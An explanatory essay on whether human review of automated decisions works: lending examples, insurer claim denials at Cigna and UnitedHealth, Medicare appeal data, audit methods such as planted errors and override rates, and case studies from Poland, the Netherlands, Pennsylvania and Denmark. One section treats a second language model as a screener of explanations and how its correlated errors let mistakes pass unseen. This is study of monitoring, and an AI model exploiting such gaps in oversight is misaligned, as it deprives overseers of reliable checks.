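| Cases that a bias test flags | Decisions that change when a listed proxy changes | Proxies nobody listed, and errors unrelated to bias |
| Cases that a second model selects | Weak or missing reasons in any file | Errors that both models make |

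A random sample of 1,000 refusals would take 100 hours to read and contain about 50 wrong ones. With a catch rate of 40%, the reviewers would correct 20 and leave the other 480 wrong refusals in place. Random sampling is a poor way to help wrongly refused applicants, but the lender can estimate how many of its refusals are wrong overall only from a random sample, because the other selective methods pick unusual cases whose error rates don't apply to the rest.

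Targeted methods work by giving reviewers a higher proportion of wrong decisions. Barach's figures on income data imply that about one in ten of the decisions with the largest score changes were harmful, against fewer than one in a hundred overall. Reviewers who read only those decisions would waste less time and be less likely to fall into a habit of agreeing. But they would miss the 45% of harmful decisions outside the selection. A lender could reasonably spend most of its review hours on a targeted method and the rest on a random sample of everything else.

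### Sending uncertain cases to people

Many organisations would find it natural to automate the clear cases and give people the doubtful ones. Sargeant and colleagues measure doubt with entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If p is the model's estimate that an applicant will default, the entropy H is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and 1 when p is 0.50. The loan applicant who scored 0.60 has an entropy of about 0.97. A lender that sent every case with an entropy above 0.95 to a person would send everyone who scored between about 0.37 and 0.63, including some applicants the model would have approved. The lender would automatically refuse an applicant who scored 0.90, which gives an entropy of 0.47, even if the score was that high because the credit file contained another person's debts.

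This seemingly neutral rule can treat groups differently. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has thinner credit histories, so the model's estimates for its members cluster near the middle. The lender might then send 25% of that group's applications to a person and only 10% of the other group's. Sargeant and colleagues point out that people in the first group wait longer and depend more on which loan officer gets their file. If the model's probabilities are less accurate for that group, some of those cases look uncertain only because of a modelling fault that the lender could fix.

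They argue that under the UK's Equality Act 2010 such a threshold could amount to indirect discrimination. The lender could defend it as a way to reduce mistakes, but would have to show that sending these cases to people has that effect. The evidence for that is weak. Sargeant and colleagues cite research by Angelova and colleagues, who found that most human overrides were no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged. A small number of people improved on the model, but nobody has a reliable way to identify them in advance.

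Selective abstention withholds the system's uncertain predictions, so the reviewer decides those cases without them. Selective friction shows the reviewer every prediction and marks the uncertain ones with a yellow flag. Sargeant and colleagues consider friction easier to defend in law because everyone goes through the same process and no information is lost. They are less sure that it improves decisions. They worry most that a reviewer will take the flag as a reason to refuse someone the model would have approved.

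Warnings also lose their effect when they appear too often. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a reoffending score at sentencing but required five written warnings with it. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges can do little to check the score and seeing it still anchors their judgment. A lender could reduce the anchoring by having reviewers record a provisional view before they see the score and the flag.

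### A second model as the first reader

A language model could read all 10,000 explanations and pass the suspicious ones to reviewers. If it flags 70% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the sound ones, reviewers receive 350 wrong refusals and 950 sound ones, which take 130 hours at six minutes each. With the same catch rate and false reversal rate as before, they correct 140 refusals and overturn about 48 sound ones, so about 75% of their reversals are right. If they had reviewed everything, they would have corrected 60 more refusals, but spent 870 more hours and overturned about 427 more sound ones.

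The weak point is the 150 wrong refusals that the screener passes, because no person will see them unless the applicants appeal. That number will be higher if the screener makes the same mistakes as the lender's model. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were highly correlated among the more accurate models, even those built by different companies. Buying the screener from another supplier therefore gives only limited protection.

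Shared bias is a particular concern in hiring, where most of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested favoured women. A screener who also favoured women might find nothing odd about a man's rejection. Even an unbiased screener couldn't detect a false explanation just by reading it.

A screener could catch more if it had the results of reruns with changed inputs as well as the explanation. It would also be safer if it could send additional cases to reviewers but never close an appeal. Regularly checking a random sample of the files it passed would show how much it was missing.

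### Bulk denials at Cigna

American health insurers have worked at this scale for years. In March 2023, the news outlet ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system at the insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it will pay for each test or treatment. Software compares each claim with the list, and company doctors sign off on denying claims that don't match.

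Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records that ProPublica reviewed. The denials took about 100 hours in total. At six minutes a claim, they would have taken 30,000 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about six years of full-time work at six minutes each. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds.

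Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied to ProPublica that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said the process used software and "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Cigna also says it applies PxDx to about 50 low-cost procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically, and reviews claims only after treatment. Doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and Cigna says most patients face no extra cost. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim and receives no more than 50 at a time.

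Parts of the two accounts are compatible. Paying 94% of claims automatically is consistent with spending a second on each of the others, and a batch of 50 fits the former doctor's description. If Cigna is right that PxDx only matches codes, the system is also about as easy to understand as any in this field. The reason for a denial, that the diagnosis isn't on the list, is true and fits in one line. On ProPublica's account, no one opened the patient's file to check whether that reason was good enough.

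Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test, saying it was not medically necessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer found the test justified seven months after he had it. The second Cigna doctor had given a bad reason for the denial despite spending enough time on the case to write a specific one.

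Patients have sued Cigna in California and Connecticut. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the California plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Judge Dale Drozd has ruled partly in Cigna's favour but left the plaintiffs room to continue, as Hilton reported in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The case had not reached trial by August 2026, when the two sides proposed in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the plaintiffs ask the court in late October to let them sue on behalf of a whole class of patients. Journalists found the 1.2-second figure in company records, and no court has tested it at trial.

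### The nH Predict lawsuit

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns a prediction that people were allegedly under pressure to follow. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with a database of about six million others. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026), from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, describes the case. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. His insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

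According to the newsletter, internal documents show that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is true, those employees lacked the authority that meaningful human involvement requires, however much time they had. UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions. It says those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

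No court has decided who is right. In February 2025, a federal judge let the case proceed on the claim that UnitedHealth broke its contracts with patients. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information on how it built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors.

The complaint about nH Predict alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Any number of the other 9,980 denials could be wrong, so the 90% figure doesn't measure the tool's error rate, although news reports and social media posts often repeat it as one.

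### What appeals reveal about denials

Official data cover far more cases than the lawsuits do. Most come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans use instead of the government's own Medicare coverage. These plans often require prior authorization, the insurer's approval before treatment. The health policy organisation KFF analysed the prior authorization figures in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), and claims under plans from the federal HealthCare.gov marketplace in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026).

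In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the HHS Office of Inspector General (2026), which audits the US health department's programmes, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The data came from 19 insurers that together cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care.

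| | Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | Nursing-facility requests, June 2024 | HealthCare.gov in-network claims, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share denied | 7.7% | 12% | 19% |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.5% | 18% | About 0.3% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 80.7% | 95% | About 34% |
| Successful appeals as a share of all denials | About 9% | About 17% | About 0.1% |

The last row, the product of the two above it, gives the share of denials that appeals are known to have corrected, not the share that were wrong. People who appeal may have better cases than those who don't, and KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has since supplied a missing document. The inspector general concludes more firmly from the 95% that insurers initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and is concerned about the patients who never appealed. The insurers'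 trade group objected to the report (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*).

Success rates also vary too much for one figure to describe all appeals. According to the American Hospital Association, a companion report found that insurers overturned 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation, with individual insurers' rates ranging from 14% to 86%. In the marketplace plans, insurers upheld about two-thirds of the denials that patients appealed.

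NaviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. These figures cover all of naviHealth's work, so they don't show what part nH Predict played.

The closest comparison to a test for bias is between people who already lived in nursing homes and everyone else. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that insurers and their contractors denied 40% of the residents' requests for skilled care, against 11% for everyone else. Residents may have different medical needs, and the inspector general asked the agency that runs Medicare to find out why the rates differed. But a reviewer who opened one file at a time could not have noticed the gap, and appeals were unlikely to expose it because fewer than one in five denials were appealed.

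### Laws that require a clinician's review

When ProPublica published its report, many states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told the reporters that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply. Newer laws make the duty more explicit. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified clinician to issue denials based on medical necessity.

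The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer denies a claim or a prior authorization as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The bill's sponsor, Julie Willoughby, told Fox News that the law ensures "a doctor, not a computer" makes medical decisions.

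An earlier version would have banned the use of AI to deny claims on medical grounds, as the text from the Arizona Legislature shows. It would also have made a denial without individual review an act of unprofessional conduct, according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. The final law contains neither provision, and it sets no minimum time, caseload limit or list of records to consult. It would be hard to call it individual review if a doctor submitted 50 denials with one click. But a doctor who opened each file for ten seconds and read the software's recommendation and one line of the patient's notes could argue that the recommendation wasn't the sole basis for the denial.

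Proving what a doctor did would require records. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* reports that under a separate Arizona law, the medical director no longer has to sign the denial of a prior authorization, but the insurer must record internally who was responsible. The name identifies whom to question, but without a record of the time spent and the documents opened, it is weak evidence of the review's quality.

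The law also applies to fewer denials than its sponsor's description suggests. In KFF's marketplace data, medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for in-network denials, while 25% were administrative and 36% were "other". An insurer that classed more denials as administrative would have to conduct fewer reviews. State insurance laws generally don't apply to plans that large employers fund themselves, and federal rules govern Medicare Advantage, where the nH Predict dispute arose.

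### What a minimum time would cost

A regulator could require a minimum time for each file or cap the number of files a reviewer handles in a day. Arizona's budget staff said they could not estimate the effect of HB 2175 in advance, according to a fact sheet from the Arizona Legislature. A rough calculation is still possible for Medicare Advantage, assuming a doctor's time costs $150 an hour.

Spending six minutes reviewing each of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 would take 410,000 hours, a year's work for about 200 full-time doctors. This would cost about $62 million a year, or less than $2 for each of the 33 million members. At twenty minutes each, the reviews would take about 670 doctors and cost roughly $6 a member. Insurers already pay for some of this time, so the extra cost would be lower.

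Reviewing a small claim can cost an insurer more than it saves by denying the claim. Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the PxDx list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A full review would have cost more than that, so Cigna would have done better to keep paying for the test. Six minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour costs $15, so a short minimum review time would have preserved most of the saving.

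A lender can't respond to higher review costs by approving everyone, because bad loans cost more than reviews. If it capped each reviewer at 60 files a day, it would need about eight reviewers for its 10,000 refusals. The cap would stop managers from demanding 500 files a day, but a reviewer could still click through 60 in ten minutes and leave the last one open to fill the time.

Reading fewer files more carefully may be a better use of the same money. The full procedure for judging a refusal takes perhaps 20 minutes, so applying it to all 10,000 refusals would take about 3,300 hours a month. Applying it only to the 1,300 files that the imagined screener selected would take about 430 hours, less than half the time needed to spend six minutes on every refusal. The lender could then spend another 100 hours on 300 files chosen at random from the 8,700 that the screener had passed. About five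 of those 300 refusals would be wrong. Correcting them would help few applicants, but the sample would alert the lender if the screener began to miss far more wrong refusals than expected.

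## Measuring whether human review works in practice

An auditor can easily check that a person signed off on each of a lender's refusals, but it is much harder to find out whether that person would have noticed a bad one. The most readily available measure is the override rate, the share of a system's decisions that reviewers change. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This figure doesn't show whether the officers had good reason to trust the system or had stopped thinking about its answers.

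### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose three lenders each refuse 1,000 applicants, and the reviewers at each one reverse 20 of the refusals.

| | Lender A | Lender B | Lender C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong refusals | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong refusals reversed | 9 | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong refusals missed | 1 | 80 | 98 |
| Sound refusals reversed | 11 | 0 | 18 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |

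Lender A has a good model and attentive reviewers. Lender B's reviewers are right whenever they act, but they miss four out of five wrong refusals. Lender C's reviewers do no better than picking 20 files at random.

A higher override rate doesn't necessarily mean better review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight. Under some of the guidance, a system's decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with it too often. A manager could respond by setting a quota for overrides, and staff could meet it by reversing decisions at random, as Lender C's reviewers in effect do.

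The override rate becomes useful once the auditor knows how often the system is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write and test software, holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. The same reasoning puts a ceiling on the catch rate:

highest possible catch rate = override rate ÷ share of decisions that are wrong

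If an independent check of a random sample finds that 5% of refusals are wrong, and reviewers reverse only 0.5% of refusals, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors, and less than that if some of their reversals are wrong.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure the catch rate directly by giving reviewers some wrong decisions and counting how many they reverse. Airports do this with X-ray screeners. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into images of real bags at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether they spotted the item. The EDPS recommends this method as a model for keeping reviewers of automated decisions alert.

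A lender could run the test with old refusals that a panel of experienced staff has agreed were wrong. The auditor would remove anything that shows the files are old and mix them into the ordinary queue. Reviewers would know that such tests happen but not which files are tests. The software would have to stop the planted files from triggering letters to real applicants.

Suppose the auditor plants 50 wrong refusals and the reviewers reverse 20. The catch rate is 40%, but another 50 files might have given a somewhat different result. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion, is:

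[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.40, n is the 50 planted files, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 28% to 54%. If the lender had promised its regulator a catch rate of at least 50%, this test would not show whether it had kept that promise. With 80 catches out of 200, the rate would still be 40%, but the interval would narrow to between 33% and 47%, and the lender would have failed to meet the promised rate.

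An overall catch rate can also hide how rarely reviewers catch biased decisions. Suppose 25 of the 50 planted files contained a plain factual mistake, such as someone else's debt, and the other 25 contained a postcode that had changed the outcome with no justification in the lender's standard. Reviewers might catch 16 of the factual mistakes but only four of the postcode cases. The overall rate would again be 40%, but the rate for the postcode cases would be 16%.

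Auditors should plant errors before any screening takes place. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. If a screening program passes only 30 of 50 planted errors to reviewers, and they reverse 20, they have caught 67% of the errors they saw, but an applicant's chance of having a wrong decision corrected is only 40%.

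Tests with planted errors can overstate how well reviewers perform, because auditors can plant only mistakes that somebody has already recognised. Planting errors also makes wrong decisions more common in the queue, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual. A second check is to audit a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. Independent staff could judge those cases again without knowing the first reviewer's decision, and any disagreements would include kinds of error that nobody had thought to plant.

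### Counting false reversals as well

A reviewer who reversed every refusal would catch all 50 planted errors. The auditor therefore needs sound refusals with known answers too, and has to read the two rates together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task, a term from psychology for picking out a faint signal among distractions. Researchers in that field separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Their usual measure is:

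d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false reversal rate)

A reviewer's ability to tell wrong refusals from sound ones can be scored by taking the share of each that they reverse, converting both shares into positions on the normal curve (the function z), and subtracting the position for sound refusals from the position for wrong ones. Someone who reverses files at random scores 0. A reviewer who reverses 40% of wrong refusals and 5% of sound ones scores 1.39, while a second reviewer who reverses 60% and 20% scores 1.09. The second reviewer corrects more wrong refusals, but does so by reversing decisions more readily overall. Among 500 wrong refusals and 9,500 sound ones, the second reviewer would correct 300 wrong refusals and overturn 1,900 sound ones.

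Because sound refusals are much more common than unsound ones, the auditor should plant more of them. If reviewers reverse five of 100 planted sound refusals, the 95% interval for the mistaken reversal rate runs from about 2% to 11%. In a month with 9,500 sound refusals, that would mean from about 200 to more than 1,000 mistaken reversals.

### Time, reasons and first impressions

The lender's computer logs offer weaker evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median review time with the time allowed for the decision, which should be longer than a competent reviewer needs. Nobody can judge a file in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged, so a very short review time can prove that a review failed. A long one doesn't prove that the review succeeded, because the reviewer may have spent part of that time on other things. A log of which documents the reviewer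 opened is stronger evidence than the review time.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises requiring reviewers to give written reasons when they agree with the system as well as when they disagree. Many organisations ask for reasons only when reviewers override the system, which makes agreeing easier. Requiring reasons for both makes them more informative, and an auditor can check whether the same sentence was pasted into hundreds of files or whether the file contradicts the reason given.

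If reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the score, the auditor can also measure how often the score changes their minds. Suppose reviewers initially favoured approving 200 applicants whom the model had refused, then switched to refusing 150 of them after seeing the score. They may have learned something from the model. But if they also switched to the model's decision on the planted files, where the model was wrong, they were deferring to it.

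The auditor should calculate all of these measures for each reviewer who has handled enough cases. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) studied child-abuse hotline staff who make decisions with the help of a risk score. Those who had made such decisions before the agency introduced the tool followed the scores less closely than newer colleagues did. An agency's average could therefore look good because of a few experienced reviewers, and worsen as they retired.

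### Comparing groups before and after review

To find out whether review reduces bias, the lender has to store both the model's decision and the final outcome. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply. The model refuses 300 from group A and 400 from group B, and the reviewers reverse 30 refusals in group A and 20 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved by the model | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
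| Approved after review | 73% | 62% | 11 points |

The review helped people in both groups but widened the gap between them. The reviewers may have been biased, or group A may have had more wrong refusals to correct. The auditor can test for bias by planting the same errors in files from both groups. If reviewers catch them more often for group A, they are treating the groups differently.

To find out what would have happened if people had decided without the model, the organisation has to withhold the model's output in some cases, preferably chosen at random.

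### Poland, the Netherlands and the courts

Almost no public bodies have published measurements like these. The evidence from deployed systems comes mostly from override counts, official inquiries and comparisons of records, so the evidence from each case is limited.

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a computer system to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on 24 pieces of information about each person. The category determined what help someone could get. According to HIIG, a German research institute, 33% of people fell into the third category, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that job centres offered them little in practice. Clerks made the final decision on each person's category, but early statistics suggested that they changed the computer's result in just under one case in 100.

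Accepting the computer's result took the clerks less work and carried less risk than changing it. AlgorithmWatch mentions that they lacked time and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the decision, and the EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how the software also recorded every change and prompted clerks to type a justification.

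The low rate does not show how many people were in the wrong category, and nobody seems to have measured that. If only 5% were, clerks corrected at most a fifth of them. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system could lead to discrimination, because the rules scored women differently from men and were more likely to put single mothers, disabled people and rural residents in the third category. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled on a narrower legal point, that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the system could use. That ruling led the government to decide to abolish the scoring by December 2019.

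From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select benefit claims for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials who checked high-scoring claims received no information about what had raised the score. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. The government resigned over the childcare benefits affair in January 2021, and that December the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly for discriminatory use of nationality.

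Inquiries of this kind can reconstruct how a failure happened, but they examine only cases known to have failed, so they can't show how often similar reviews succeed. The model was also only one cause of the failure. Officials applied the law so harshly that a family could lose its whole benefit over a small error, and a faithful explanation of the risk score would not have changed that.

In American courts, judges often overrule risk scores, so deference is less of a problem than inconsistency. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises research on scores meant to reduce the number of people jailed before trial. That number fell much less than expected or not at all, largely because judges differed so much in how closely they followed the recommendations. In Kentucky, the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to use the scores. Judges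 in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges were more likely to overrule a low or moderate score when the defendant was Black.

These studies compare court records from before and after a tool was introduced, or compare defendants with the same score. They can show that the pattern of decisions changed, but not that a particular override was wrong, because the judge may have heard something in court that the score left out. Still, such facts seem unlikely to explain all of a racial pattern.

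### Child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, whose child-protection hotline began using an algorithm in August 2016. Staff who decide whether to investigate a call know what the caller said and see a score from 1 to 20 based on records about the family. If one of the underlying predictions is 18 or above, they can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

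For some time, a technical fault fed wrong values into the calculation, so some of the scores staff saw were miscalculated. This made it possible to check whether staff caught errors, as in a planted-error test. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was miscalculated, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff could not see the correct score, so they must have drawn on the call and the family's records.

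Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, which limits what researchers can learn from the fault about serious errors. The "right" scores were only the model's predictions when it worked properly, so comparing against them would not detect any bias they contained against some families.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool had not significantly changed the racial gap. Researchers who later examined four years of decisions estimated that, if the county had always followed the algorithm, Black children would have been investigated at a rate 20 percentage points higher than White children. The gap in the decisions staff actually made was 9 points. A 2026 analysis found that the tool had narrowed racial gaps in investigations and in removals from home.

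These findings are compatible if the score made staff more consistent and staff corrected some of its excesses. But the county never let the algorithm decide alone, so the 20-point gap is a calculation of what would have happened if it had. A smaller gap also shows better decisions only if the investigations that staff avoided would have been needless.

A randomised trial of a similar tool gives stronger evidence on outcomes. Child-welfare workers saw a score for some cases, chosen at random, and were free to ignore it. Children in those cases went to hospital with injuries 29% less often, although the share of families under investigation stayed the same. Because the cases were chosen at random, the difference is hard to attribute to anything other than the score. However, the trial measured whether a model's advice improves human decisions, not whether people catch the model's mistakes.

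### Recruiters in Denmark

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a program recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the recommendations before doing their own search, or skip them. The data cover 58,765 vacancies and about 1.35 million contacts with candidates.

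Kaya and Bogers calculated the share of women in the database who were selected and divided it by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment by this measure, and a lower ratio means women were less likely than men to be selected.

| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
| --- | --- |
| The program's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Those whom recruiters contacted from the recommendations | 0.79 |
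| Those whom recruiters contacted after skipping the recommendations | 0.81 |
| All those whom recruiters contacted after checking the recommendations | 0.85 |
| Those found by searching after checking the recommendations | 0.88 |

People and recommendations together produced the most equal lists, and the ratio rose at each step that demanded more of the recruiter's attention, from viewing a candidate to contacting one. But recruiters decided for themselves when to use the recommendations, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. Among the fields that men or women dominate most, the ratio varied enormously, from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. If recruiters skipped the recommendations more often in fields with low ratios, working without the program would look less fair than it is. (The gap between 0.81 and 0.85 is also smaller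 than the text of the paper suggests. Kaya and Bogers give it as 0.063, but their own figures, 0.813 and 0.854, differ by 0.041.)

A comparison within the same vacancies avoids this problem. Where recruiters checked the recommendations, the ratio was 0.71 at the top of the program's list and 0.79 among the people they chose to contact from it. This is decent evidence that human selection reduced the program's bias against women. Jobindex hides names and photographs, so the recruiters were not using either to do this.

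The study is less relevant to explanations. Kaya and Bogers describe the recruiters' screens without mentioning any reasons for the recommendations, and nobody had to justify a rejection. They also compared women and men across the whole database rather than among equally qualified people, and Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually hired.

### The argument that oversight makes matters worse

Green objects to laws that let agencies use risky systems on condition that a person oversees them. He accepts that a reviewer sometimes catches an error, but most of the evidence suggests that people oversee these systems badly, following wrong advice, rejecting good advice, and trusting a system more when it comes with an explanation. He argues that the requirement does harm because it still reassures the public, so agencies adopt systems that they would otherwise have had to improve or abandon.

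Whether human review reduces wrongful decisions depends on what would have happened without it. A lender's model might wrongly refuse 500 people, and reviewers might reverse 200 of those refusals. If the lender would have used the model anyway, the review clearly benefits those 200 people. But if regulators allowed the model only because of the review, and the lender's staff had previously made 250 wrongful refusals on their own, using the model with review has raised the number of wrongful refusals from 250 to 300.

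Green gives *State v. Loomis* as an example of the reassurance that human review offers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court required written warnings about the reoffending score and said that the score must not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. As Green observes, a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, so it has to be good enough to change them. The court should have examined the score instead of relying on the judge's discretion.

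He also argues that oversight shifts blame from those who choose a system to those who operate it. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigation. The detective had done poor work, but he had not decided to buy the system. The chief said that facial recognition had not failed, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

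The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The operator often had little control over what the machine did. An operator who has only watched for hours has to take over in an emergency, which Elish, quoted by the EDPS, calls "something humans do not do well".

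A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 fits her description. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. Investigators found that the driver was distracted and that Uber's supervision of its safety drivers was inadequate. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

A loan reviewer could end up in the same position. If a regulator finds that the lender's refusals discriminate by postcode, the lender can produce a reviewer's signature on each one, even though the reviewer may have had six minutes per file and no information about what the postcode stood for. Green thinks operators can still be responsible, depending on whether anyone could reasonably have done what the organisation asked of them.

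### Authority, competence and independence

One reply is that Green describes bad oversight, and that organisations can do better. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges that research has produced mixed results and tries to specify what effective oversight requires. The EDPS adopts the paper's four conditions: reviewers should have the means to intervene, enough information to judge a decision, the freedom to act on their judgment, and intentions that suit the role.

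The last condition covers a reviewer's incentives as well as their character. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and had the power to stop false debts, but many approved notices without a proper review because managers' targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

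Johann Laux, whose work the EDPS describes, proposes institutionalised distrust, which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be biased, careless or self-interested. Under his proposal, organisations would rotate people through oversight roles, have several people decide together, publish the results of tests of their reviewers, and answer to courts. The EDPS also recommends regular external audits. Independence matters because a lender that marks its own planted-error test has an incentive to plant easy errors.

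These measures address the complaint that human oversight is ineffective better than the complaint that it legitimises bad systems. Green argues that perfect reviewers would make the legitimacy problem worse. If they removed every error from a system that should not exist, such as one used for unjust surveillance, its critics would lose their best argument against it.

His own proposal places the main decision before anyone uses the system. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable. It would consider whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the system is, how much the decision depends on individual judgment, and whether rigorous tests have shown the algorithm to be trustworthy. If judgment matters a great deal and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If judgment matters less and the algorithm is trustworthy, it can decide with little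 human involvement, and too much involvement may even make its decisions worse.

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must then produce evidence that they can. Green suggests experimenting first with members of the public, which is cheap and quick, and then with the staff who will do the job. The agency would publish its case and could not proceed until the public or an elected body had approved it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required this kind of approval for surveillance technology since 2018. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

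Public approval has no obvious equivalent for a private lender, though a regulator could demand the written case and the test results. The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under an authority's supervision. In *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, a doctoral thesis outline, Baldini suggests using these sandboxes to find out which forms of oversight work before companies adopt them widely. Testing before adoption can't guarantee later performance, since staff tire and get used to a system. But it would at least reverse the burden of proof, because a reviewer now counts as a safeguard until somebody shows otherwise.

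### When to keep the review and when to stop it

Where people have improved on a system's decisions, they could use information or options beyond what the system gave them. Allegheny's staff knew what the caller had said, and Jobindex's recruiters could search for other candidates. Both groups could depart from the system's advice, and many had done the same work without it. By contrast, Polish clerks had little time and risked trouble if they disagreed with the system, and Dutch officials did not know why they were looking at a file. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows which matters most.

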